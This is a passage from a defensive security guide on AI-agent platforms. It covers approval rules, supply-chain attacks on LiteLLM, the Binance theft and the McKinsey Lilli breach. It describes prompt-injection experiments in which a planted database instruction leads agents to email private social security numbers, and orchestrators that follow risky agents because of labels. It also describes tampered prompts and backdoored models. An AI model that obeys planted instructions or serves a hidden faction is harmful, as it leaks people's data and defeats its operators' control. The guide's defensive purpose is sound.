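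For this reason, the choice of approvers matters as much as their number. Google (2025) requires an approver to have permission to carry out the action, which keeps out people without the necessary authority but means that the requester and the approver come from the same small group. The checklist item published by Tenable allows approvers who do not have the administrator's role. An approver from the audit department, with a different manager, would be harder for a faction of engineers to recruit, but she would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous request.

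### Ways around the rule

An attacker who can switch off the second approval doesn't need a second account. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* says that a super administrator, Google's highest administrator role, can turn off the approval requirement for new sensitive changes across the whole organisation. Snowflake guards against this by requiring every approval policy to cover changes to the approval system. It also requires approval before anyone resets an approver's password, and does not let logins meant for software act as approvers.

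Sometimes an organisation has to switch off an approval rule. In Intune, for example, a rule covering role changes can block the changes needed to make the approval system work. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the rule, fix the roles and create the rule again. An organisation should check in advance that one person cannot delete the rule alone, and should set a deadline for restoring it.

Products may also exempt the most powerful users from approval. Microsoft's *Enforce policy approval settings for admins* announced that from August 2024 Global Administrators could no longer bypass the approval settings on packages of access rights. Commvault's backup software lets organisations exclude chosen users from individual approval rules, so those users can still act alone.

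Attackers might also create an approver of their own. Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat* describes a defence in which new approvers must wait 24 hours before they can approve anything. The reported wipe at Stryker took three hours, but with this delay attackers would have to stay unnoticed for a day before using a new approver. An alert to the existing approvers would make that harder.

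Approval out of habit is harder to prevent. An approver who sees thirty routine requests a day may stop reading them, and a busy colleague may approve anything from a familiar name. Google shows the approver the current setting beside the proposed one. A platform for AI agents should also calculate and show how many agents the change would affect and what new actions it would allow them to take. The approver should rely on this information more than on the requester's explanation, because an attacker can write a convincing one. For the most dangerous commands, the approver should phone the requester on a known number. An organisation can also occasionally send test requests that should be refused and count how many are approved.

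Attackers can also get around these protections through recovery systems, which need broad access. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) reported that attackers may have obtained secrets that Commvault stored for its Microsoft 365 backup service, which gave them access to customers' Microsoft 365 systems. CISA believed the activity might be part of a wider campaign against cloud applications with default settings and elevated permissions, so narrower permissions were probably the missing safeguard.

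A similar attack followed in October 2026. Jones (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, reported that an attacker had used compromised credentials to get into the systems of ConnectWise's customers. Microsoft confirmed that the attack involved a trusted ConnectWise application. ConnectWise suspended the backup service and two connected services, and said it had no evidence that backup data had been compromised. An organisation that backs up its AI agents' settings should let the backup service copy them, but require two people to approve before it can restore or change anything.

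Recovery accounts, the emergency logins that are often exempt from the usual rules, need protection too. Perez recommends keeping their credentials in a physically secure place, not on a device that the management system controls. The organisation can require two people to retrieve them, send an alert whenever anyone uses them and change them afterwards. Snowflake handles emergencies through its support staff, who can intervene after a formal request. The customer then doesn't have to keep a password with full access in a safe, but depends on how well Snowflake checks who is asking.

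### Delay and exemptions

Reviewing requests usually takes approvers little time. Forty requests a week, at ten minutes each, would take less than seven hours. Waiting for approval can be a bigger problem, especially if a fault appears at night and no approver is awake. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so anyone with an urgent change has to contact them directly. Snowflake notifies approvers by email. An organisation can reduce the wait with a rota of approvers, and Microsoft recommends planning an emergency route and reviewing each use afterwards.

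Requiring approval for everything would also make administrators more likely to approve requests carelessly. In 2025, Google replaced what it called an "all or nothing" system with one that lets organisations choose which actions need a second approval. Microsoft suggests requiring a second approval first for role changes and device wipes. On an AI management platform, an administrator should be able to read logs, correct a typing error in an agent's public description or pause a malfunctioning agent without waiting for a colleague.

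A rule of thumb is to let one person reduce an agent's powers but require two people to increase them. If an agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, waiting for a second approver gives the thief time to take more. Waiting a few hours to give an agent access to more accounts rarely does much harm.

However, pausing an agent that checks payments, monitors other agents or enforces security rules should always require a second approval, because these agents protect the organisation. Pausing one that blocks suspicious refunds, for example, could be the first step in a theft. An administrator could also do serious damage through many small commands, such as pausing 1,000 agents one at a time, so the platform should count commands over a period. It might let one person pause ten agents in an hour and require a second approval for the eleventh.

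The same rule can obstruct the lawful leadership. In Snowflake's system a single rejection ends a request, so a faction with one approver could keep blocking the removal of an accomplice. An organisation can limit this by letting a rejected request go to a different group of approvers and by excluding anyone whose own access is at stake. But each additional approver gives an attacker another account to capture, or a faction another person to recruit.

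## Protect the instructions and software that the platform distributes

A rival faction can take command of an organisation's agents without capturing an administrator account, by altering the instructions or software that the platform sends out. The administrators can still sign in, and the registry still lists the same agents with the same permissions, but the agents behave differently. Requiring a second approval for the platform's commands won't stop this if the change is made outside the platform's console.

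### What an intruder could alter

An agent's AI model receives standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every task. At a tax authority, these might specify which claims the refund agents should send to a clerk. The agents also depend on a choice of model, a list of tools, reference documents and the software that runs them.

| Target | Possible change at the tax authority | Why staff might miss it |
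|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Refund agents stop sending certain firms' claims to a clerk | They handle all other claims as before |
| Choice of model | Requests go to a model that the faction has modified | The agents keep their names and permissions |
| Tool list | A lookalike replaces the tool that verifies bank accounts | The agents still record a completed check |
| Reference documents | A false entry appears in the list of approved firms | The agents follow their instructions correctly |
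| Software updates | New code copies the agents' credentials | The update arrives through the usual channel |

Only the last of these requires new software. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that many assistants keep their instructions and retrieval settings as ordinary database entries. Anyone who can write to the database can change how the assistant behaves.

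### McKinsey's assistant Lilli

Lilli is the internal AI assistant of McKinsey, a consulting firm with more than 43,000 employees. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed its own AI agent at Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a login and within two hours could read from and write to Lilli's main database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI.

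Lilli lacked basic safeguards. Its programming interface had more than 200 connection points, of which 22 required no login, and a flaw in one of those 22 gave outsiders access to the database. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files within reach. It also found 95 configurations, made up of system prompts and model settings, and reported that its agent could write to the database that held the prompts. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes all 95 as writable system prompts, which goes slightly further than CodeWall's description.

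CodeWall informed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the 22 openings the next day. McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* accepts that the flaw was probably real and serious, but questions the claimed scope. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. It also did not separate the records its agent could have reached from those it opened or copied, so CodeWall's figures and McKinsey's statement could both be true. Price said in CodeWall's defence that McKinsey had read and amended the post before publication, but this doesn't mean McKinsey confirmed every figure.

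McKinsey's quick repair is good evidence that outsiders could get in. The evidence that they could also rewrite the prompts is weaker, because it comes only from CodeWall. CodeWall said an attacker could have changed the prompts, for example to slant the financial advice that consultants received, but did not claim to have changed any itself. It said such a change would leave "no log trail", but the commentary objects that this depends on what the database records.

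Lilli had been running for more than two years, and McKinsey's statement covered access to client data but not whether anyone had altered the assistant's instructions. Wharton recommends asking this after every such breach and retesting the system's answers if necessary.

### Kaseya, a management tool that spread ransomware

Attackers were using management software to reach many organisations at once before AI agents were common. Kaseya's VSA software lets IT companies manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, criminals linked to the group REvil got past VSA's login using a flaw that Kaseya had not yet fixed. They then sent ransomware, which keeps files encrypted until the victim pays, to the computers VSA managed. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, they used VSA's standard functions, and there was no evidence that they had altered its code.

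The attack hit fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers but as many as 1,500 businesses that those customers served, according to The Record's *Kaseya*. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed its 800 stores for almost a week, according to the encyclopedia article *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack*. Kaseya shut down its own cloud servers as a precaution and began restoring service on 11 July, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021).

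The missing safeguard was a patch for the flaw, which Dutch researchers had already reported to Kaseya. They were working with the company when the attack began (Cisco Talos, 2021). VSA was genuine, so checking its authenticity would not have helped. The managed computers would have needed a way to reject software that nobody outside the server had approved, even when it came from a genuine server.

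### How LiteLLM came to carry malicious code

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that organisations use to send requests to AI models from many companies. It often holds the organisation's keys to those models. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public repository for Python software.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Attackers planted a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's build system, which turns source code into finished releases, did not specify which version of Trivy to use. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that Trivy also ran in the same environment that held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. They believe the malicious version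 stole those passwords.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that the attackers bypassed its build system and did not change the public source code. The malicious code searched each computer it ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Organisations that used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components, avoided the attack.

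A mistake by the attackers helped expose the attack. Their code kept starting new copies of itself until one user's computer ran out of memory, which led the user to investigate. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to alert PyPI. It also says that the project owner's account closed a public warning and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. Users who relied on the project's page for warnings could have missed this one.

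LiteLLM said the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI ran the store and published a timeline, so its figure is probably more reliable. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, but the number of victims was smaller because automated systems can download the same version many times.

The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK described the figure as reconstructed exposure that still needed independent verification, so it is not a count of confirmed breaches.

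The best-documented victim is Mercor, a $10 billion company that supplies training data to AI developers. It confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed.

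These accounts describe theft, and none reports that the attackers commanded a victim's agents. But a gateway carries both the instructions sent to a model and the answers it returns, so malicious code in the gateway could in principle alter either.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM had promised better release controls after March, but attackers got through again in October, this time through LiteLLM's own experimental platform for running AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that staff had accidentally published the platform's master key in May. They removed the file but did not cancel the key.

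On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its source code. The agents needed the token only to propose changes to code, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and carried all the owner's permissions. The attacker could use it to control all the company's code and steal the tokens of two engineers.

On 21 October the attacker redirected the project's release system to a copy of the project. The copy's name differed from the original's by a single hyphen (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). The project's genuine release system then built, signed and published the malicious version. Its signature and origin therefore both looked correct (Cornelißen, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, 2026).

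LiteLLM normally required each release to have a second approval from a special account tied to a device in its office. Earlier that week, it had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

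PyPI quarantined the malicious version after about an hour and three-quarters. By then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, and the attacker was soon testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach when Martin wrote on 26 October. The malicious version also installed a hidden program that could fetch and run further code, so the attacker could have done more than steal credentials.

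### Store instructions separately and sign them

The defences work best in sequence, because each covers some gaps left by the others. An organisation can begin by moving its agents' instructions, tool lists and choice of model out of the database that holds ordinary work. The assistant needs permission to read these settings but not to change them. If McKinsey had stored Lilli's prompts this way, a flaw in the chat database would not by itself have let an intruder rewrite them.

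The same principle applies to building software. After March, LiteLLM planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a malicious scanner could not read the publishing credentials. It also planned to replace long-lasting credentials with temporary ones.

Separate storage doesn't stop someone who has permission to change the settings. It is also hard to use for reference documents, which staff may need to update every day. The tax authority could let staff edit general guidance freely but restrict changes to its list of approved firms as strictly as changes to the agents' instructions, because a false entry could send money to the wrong place.

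The next defence is a digital signature, which the publisher calculates from a file's exact contents using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. The software that runs the agents should check the signature each time it loads their instructions, because a check only at installation would miss later changes in the database. It should refuse to load any instructions that fail the check.

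The signing key should not be on the management platform, or an intruder there could sign false instructions. Keeping the key elsewhere would also have helped in a case like Kaseya's, because a captured server could have passed on signed software but could not have signed its own.

An attacker might also bring back an old version, which would still have a valid signature. If the tax authority had lowered its refund limit after a fraud, restoring last year's instructions would raise it again. Each version needs a number inside the signed contents, and the agents should refuse any version with a lower number than the last one they used. If the authority needs to return to an earlier version, it can sign the old text again under a higher number.

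If LiteLLM had been signing its releases in March, users who checked the signatures could have noticed that the malicious versions had not come through the normal release process. The project later began signing its container images, but these signatures did not help in October, when the attacker used the genuine release system to sign the malicious version.

### Have a second person review the exact change

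Before anyone signs a new version, a second person should compare it with the old one. The system should then sign exactly the text that the reviewer saw and cancel the approval if anybody edits it. The reviewer also needs to see changes to the release system itself. The October attacker first tried to redirect that system through the normal approval process and failed, because LiteLLM strictly limited who could approve the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off.

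No single account, including the owner's, should therefore be able to remove the review. Approving from a dedicated device adds protection because a thief who copies a token does not get the device. LiteLLM's temporary rule lacked this protection, which its normal rule had.

Reviewers can also approve a harmful change because each part looks reasonable on its own. One request might exempt firms on a certain list from extra checks, and another might add a firm to the list a month later. A reviewer who sees only the second request may not realise that it lets the firm collect refunds without those checks. The review screen should show how the combined settings will change what the agents do, for example by running the current and proposed settings on the same hundred past claims.

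### Compare what is running with a known good copy

Someone may still change an agent's settings after the review or get around the signature check. To detect this, the organisation can keep a copy of every approved version on a separate system and regularly compare it with what the agents are using. This can be done automatically by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents and change if the file does. The comparison has to use the files the agents have loaded, because the platform's registry may still list the approved version when an agent is using a different one.

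After March, LiteLLM used this method on 20 earlier PyPI releases, and all of them matched the public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also treats a mismatch between published source code and the finished package as a warning sign. The same comparison could have exposed the October version despite its valid signature, because the package contained malicious code that was not in the official source code.

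A comparison cannot find a change that is already in the good copy. It is also less useful for models that an organisation rents, because the organisation has no file to examine. The organisation can ask the model the same test questions every week and look for changes in the answers, but answers also vary for reasons other than tampering, and the test may miss a change that affects only rare cases.

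### Release changes in stages

A staged release limits the damage from a bad version that has passed the earlier checks. The tax authority might give new instructions to 10 of its refund agents, watch them for two days, and then extend the change to 100 agents and finally to the rest. A person who did not write the change should decide whether to continue. The system should also prevent anyone acting alone from skipping a stage.

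Staged release works well against changes that have frequent effects but poorly against those whose effects are rare. Suppose an altered instruction misdirects one refund in 2,000 and each agent handles 20 refunds a day. In two days the first 10 agents would handle 400 refunds, and the chance that at least one would be misdirected is 1 − (1,999/2,000)⁴⁰⁰, or 18%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 6,000 refunds, or 30 days, and someone would still have to notice the error.

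The authority could save time by testing the new version on past claims without making any payments. The test would still miss a change that takes effect only on a future date or only for a firm that has not yet applied.

An organisation can wait before installing new versions of outside software. PyPI recommends this and gives three days as an example. It also recommends locking each component to a version and hash that the organisation has checked. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, since PyPI quarantined each within three hours.

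Waiting may be less safe than that record suggests. The March attackers were discovered because they crashed a computer, and more careful code might have lasted longer than three days. But a security researcher reported the October attack within half an hour, so discovery does not always depend on such a mistake.

A waiting period also delays security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can study a published fix and exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. It now plans to give some users early, private access to fixes for the most severe flaws. PyPI advises organisations to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. They should first confirm that the fix addresses a real flaw, because an attacker could label a malicious version as urgent.

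### When the alteration comes before the signature

All these defences have trouble with a model that somebody altered before its developer signed it, because the signature will be valid and every copy will match the approved one. A model is also harder to review than written instructions, because it consists of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how it will act in every situation. In the extreme case, a developer's staff could train a model to secretly serve a particular person or group.

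For ordinary software, two teams can build the same source code separately and compare the results. This would have caught the October release if the second team had used the official source. This comparison is much harder for a large AI model, because training is expensive and two runs rarely produce identical models. A developer can instead keep signed records of the training data and each stage of training, and require two people to approve changes to either. These measures make secret changes harder, but they don't prove the approved data is harmless.

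An organisation that buys a model usually can't check any of this itself. It can test the model, avoid using the same model both to do sensitive work and to check that work, and set limits outside the model's control. If the tax authority's payment system refuses any refund above a set amount without a clerk's approval, an altered model can't raise that limit by itself, although it could still send smaller refunds to the wrong people.

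## Check who is giving an agent orders and limit what it can pass on

An agent with approved instructions and genuine software can still act for the wrong person. An attacker may pose as a user whose orders the agent accepts, or get an agent with few permissions to pass a request to one with more. These methods don't need an administrator account, and because they leave the instructions and software that the platform distributes unchanged, signatures and file comparisons won't reveal them.

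### Confirm who is giving the order

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, gave each agent a token and treated anyone who presented that token as the agent. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the site's database, with about 1.5 million of these tokens, open to anyone on the internet. An outsider could have posted and sent messages as any agent on the site. They could also have rewritten existing posts, which thousands of other agents read and might have taken as instructions.

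The database lacked a rule limiting which records each visitor could read or change. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code. Wiz reported the fault on 31 January at 22:06 UTC. The site's first repair stopped outsiders from reading the tokens but still let them edit posts, and the site closed the last opening just under three hours after the report. Wiz's researchers did not describe any criminal use of the tokens, but they also found keys to other companies' AI services in private messages on the site.

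A Moltbook token gave its holder much less power than an administrator account would. The holder could speak as an agent on one website, but could not use the tools and files that the agent had elsewhere. The site was also less important than its number of agents suggests, because only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Inside an organisation, however, agents act on each other's messages. If a tax authority's payment agent released refunds whenever it received a message with the checking agent's token, a thief with that token could release refunds too.

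A flaw in ServiceNow's software (CVE-2025-12420) came closer to giving outsiders command. It let someone without a login pose as any user and run agents with that user's permissions. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw and showed that an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could have one of ServiceNow's ready-made agents create a new administrator account. The software accepted the email address and a secret that was the same for every customer as proof of identity, so the outsider never had to pass the customer's two-step login.

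ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. On 30 October 2025 it fixed most of the systems it hosts for customers, and it also supplied the update to customers who host their own. When it disclosed the flaw in January 2026, it knew of nobody who had exploited it.

The two cases need different fixes. ServiceNow's software needed to require real proof of identity before it ran an agent for anyone. Moltbook's tokens were real proof, but they worked for anyone who had a copy. A platform can make copies useless by linking each token to a secret key that stays on the machine where the agent runs. An agent then needs a new registration each time it moves to another machine, which is inconvenient for organisations that shift work between data centres. The link also gives no protection if the attacker controls the machine itself.

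### The confused deputy

An agent that has correctly identified who is asking may still give them something they have no right to. Suppose the tax authority's letter-answering agent is permitted to read every taxpayer's file. A man writes in under his own name and asks how much his business partner declared last year, which he has no right to know. If the agent looks up the figure and puts it in its reply, the database will record a permitted action by a genuine agent. A program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, as this agent does, is called a confused deputy.

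Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. It had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save some output under the name of a billing file in that directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

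AI agents are more prone to this than compilers. A compiler takes requests in a fixed format, so its programmers can decide in advance what each request may do. An agent takes requests in ordinary language and chooses which tools to use. Its orders and the material it works on also both arrive as text, so a sentence in a taxpayer's letter can look like an instruction from the authority. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

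Organisations make the problem worse when they give one agent the combined permissions of everyone it serves, which is easier than keeping a separate set for each person. Agents can also drop information about the requester as they pass work on. By the third handover, the man's question may have become an order to look up a file, with nothing to show who wanted it or why.

A permission check works the same way however innocent a request sounds. Developers also train models to refuse suspicious requests, which prevents many mistakes, but a model can refuse only what it recognises as suspicious, and a request that looks routine may come from anyone.

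### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and that North Korea denied it. Binance published an initial incident report on 3 November. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* details the report's timeline.

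The attackers had been preparing for months. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's cryptocurrency wallets searched for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. A supposed project director contacted him on a recruitment site, and he later had a video interview with the supposed chief executive of a fake company. The interviewer asked him to download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

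On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more computers, one belonging to the first engineer and the other to a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on servers. Binance had replaced this engineer's computer and credentials in June, but he still needed access to do his job, so he was still a useful target in October.

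Nine days later the attackers signed in to the third engineer's computer, deployed a container with the first engineer's credentials and ran a script against Binance's wallet-signing service, which creates the digital signatures that authorise transfers. Within four minutes five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and bitcoin and other currencies followed. The attackers did not need the wallets' secret keys. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it had found no sign that any key had leaked.

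The signing service appears to have acted as a confused deputy. It had the authority to move the money, which the attackers lacked, and it signed the transfers they requested through the container. Based on the published timeline, the most important missing safeguard seems to have been a check by the signing service. It could have refused large transfers requested by a newly deployed program until someone outside the wallet team confirmed them.

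The attackers also got the service to give their own program partial control over one of the Ethereum wallets. Halting Binance's ordinary withdrawals would not cancel this permission, so money could keep leaving until someone revoked it. Revoking it was difficult because the wallet split its signing power among several parties. This protects against the theft of one key, but it meant that staff had to work out a procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first, and Binance cancelled the permission 14 minutes later.

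Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover all losses from its own funds. By 3 November, it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, but Binance had not yet recovered this money. When customers could withdraw again, they took out $4.65 billion in nine and a half hours on 1 November and deposited only $1.01 billion. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), the company rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers.

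### What nobody has explained about the AI tool

Binance has not said how the attackers used its AI tool to reach the other two computers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reported that the company was withholding some technical details to keep criminals from using them to plan new attacks. According to the timeline, the tool helped the attackers get into the engineers' computers, and they attacked the signing service with stolen credentials. Constantin described a larger role for the tool, writing that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets.

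Several explanations fit these facts. The tool may have been an agent with permission to run commands on engineers' computers, which would make it another confused deputy. It may have stored credentials that the attackers copied. Or the attackers may have used it to send colleagues a file that looked trustworthy because it came from an internal system. The first would call for a check on who was giving the agent orders, the second for better storage of credentials, and the third for a check on files from internal systems. Until Binance says more, the theft is weak evidence for any one of these defences.

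In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI. The rest of the timeline supports him. Fake interviews and tampered installers were familiar enough that Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts that year. But the new tool may not have been decisive, because the attackers already controlled a computer on the wallet team's network of colleagues and might have found another way to the other two.

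An independent review could settle some of this. Bulusu reported on 24 November that Binance had hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains (*Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, 2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) describes Verichains' work as a comprehensive independent review. According to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026), the firms will examine Binance's current systems and its future security, so they may not reconstruct what the AI tool did in October. As of early December, no findings from them are publicly known.

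### An experiment with a planted instruction

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests how a false order can travel between agents. The researchers built a small personnel system in which an orchestrator directed two agents, one that looked up records in a database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users could have the database agent read the private table. When anyone else used the system, the agent could not see that the private table existed.

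The attacker in the experiment had no such privilege, so asking for the numbers directly would have failed. The researchers planted an instruction in the public table, where a junior employee or a customer might be able to add text. They then had a privileged user ask a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in. If the attack worked, the database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers with the user's privileges and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

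The researchers tried ten attacks, each with and without the attacker knowing how the database was organised. They ran each version ten times for every combination of five questions and three database sizes, making 3,000 runs for each of five models. A run counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the average number of questions needed for one successful theft, with the range across the three databases.

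| Model running all the agents | Attacker knew the database layout | Attacker did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no thefts in the others | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

All five models date from 2025, so a defender can't use these rates to predict how often a current model would fail. But even a low rate can matter. At one theft per 500 questions, the chance of at least one theft in 500 questions is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or 63%. Naik and colleagues estimate that a company of 100 people could leak data within five days at that rate. They assume that each person asks one question a day and that every question comes from a privileged user and involves the planted text, so a leak at a real company would probably take longer.

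Claude Sonnet 4 did not keep its perfect record when the researchers changed the design. In one variation, they removed the email agent and planted an instruction to copy the numbers into the public table. The model followed that instruction once in every 78 to 500 questions, depending on the database. The researchers suggest it may have learned to avoid suspicious email addresses in particular.

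Another variation kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator but used GPT-4.1 mini for the agents below it. Thefts then succeeded once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had reworded the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator no longer recognised it as suspicious. With the models swapped, four of the six test conditions produced no thefts. An organisation that uses its best model as the orchestrator and cheaper models for the agents that read outside material may therefore get little protection from the better model.

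The access rules worked throughout the experiment, since the database released private records only in a privileged user's session. But the rules did not require checking whether the user's question needed private records, or whether the email address belonged to anyone in the company.

### Orchestrators that trust a label

An attacker may also get work assigned to a compromised agent by changing how that agent appears to the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator could consult four agents about a job such as clearing disk space or installing software. Three of the agents served the user, and the fourth had a risky goal, which might be to ignore a danger, carry out a planted attack or seek more authority.

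The orchestrator saw a label for each agent that gave, depending on the task, the agent's model, whether it was a top or a cheaper model, or whether it came from the same family as the orchestrator's own. The researchers sometimes hid or swapped the labels. They tested eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM 5.2 and 4.7, and MiniMax M3 and M2.5. They ran these in three programs that connect models to tools (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), which gave 16 combinations and 27,826 valid runs.

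Orchestrators obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the final action, which the risky agent's answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. An attacker who can edit a label can therefore make orchestrators much more likely to obtain an agent's answer and somewhat more likely to act on it. An organisation should treat changes to agents' names and descriptions in its registry as sensitive, even though they grant no permissions.

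In the paper's experiment, orchestrators still followed risky advice, or let the risky agent do the work, in an average of 72.0% of runs where another agent's evidence contradicted that advice. The rate ranged from 48.0% for MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode. These runs were a small part of the experiment. The researchers list only 760 runs under authority that persisted after contradiction, and in most tasks no contradicting evidence arrived. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the runs, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 96 was good but far from perfect.

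Consulting more agents helped only partly. Orchestrators that consulted all four adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks in which at least one agent gave it, compared with 63.8% when they could choose how many to consult. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread to later work fell by only five percentage points. The timing of corrections mattered more, as risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards. Once an agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

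Mao and colleagues then tried three defences, with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid the labels, the second proved they were genuine, and the third required a check before any agent changed files. Each cell below gives the final harm score (higher is worse) and the time per task in seconds.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6; 153 s | 16.7; 285 s | 20.6; 132 s |
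| Hide the labels | 18.1; 270 s | 14.4; 287 s | 22.1; 160 s |
| Prove the labels | 24.1; 266 s | 16.9; 269 s | 23.4; 139 s |
| Check before acting | 17.3; 341 s | 17.7; 370 s | 21.6; 187 s |

Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements of the agents' behaviour and results, but reduced final harm only in OpenClaw. Checking before acting took more than twice as long in OpenCode and lowered the harm only slightly. It made most measurements worse in OpenClaw, probably because that program returned too few of the agents' answers for the check to be useful.

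Proving that the labels were genuine raised the final harm in all three programs. A genuine agent can still give dangerous advice, and proof of its identity may have led the orchestrator to give that advice more weight. Identity checks are still useful because the software that grants permissions must identify each agent exactly. But the orchestrator's model can evaluate an answer without being told which model wrote it, so a platform can verify every agent's identity and hide the labels from the orchestrator. The orchestrator then can't use the labels for legitimate purposes, such as sending hard jobs to the strongest model, so fixed rules outside it would have to do that.

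### Give each task its own short-lived credential

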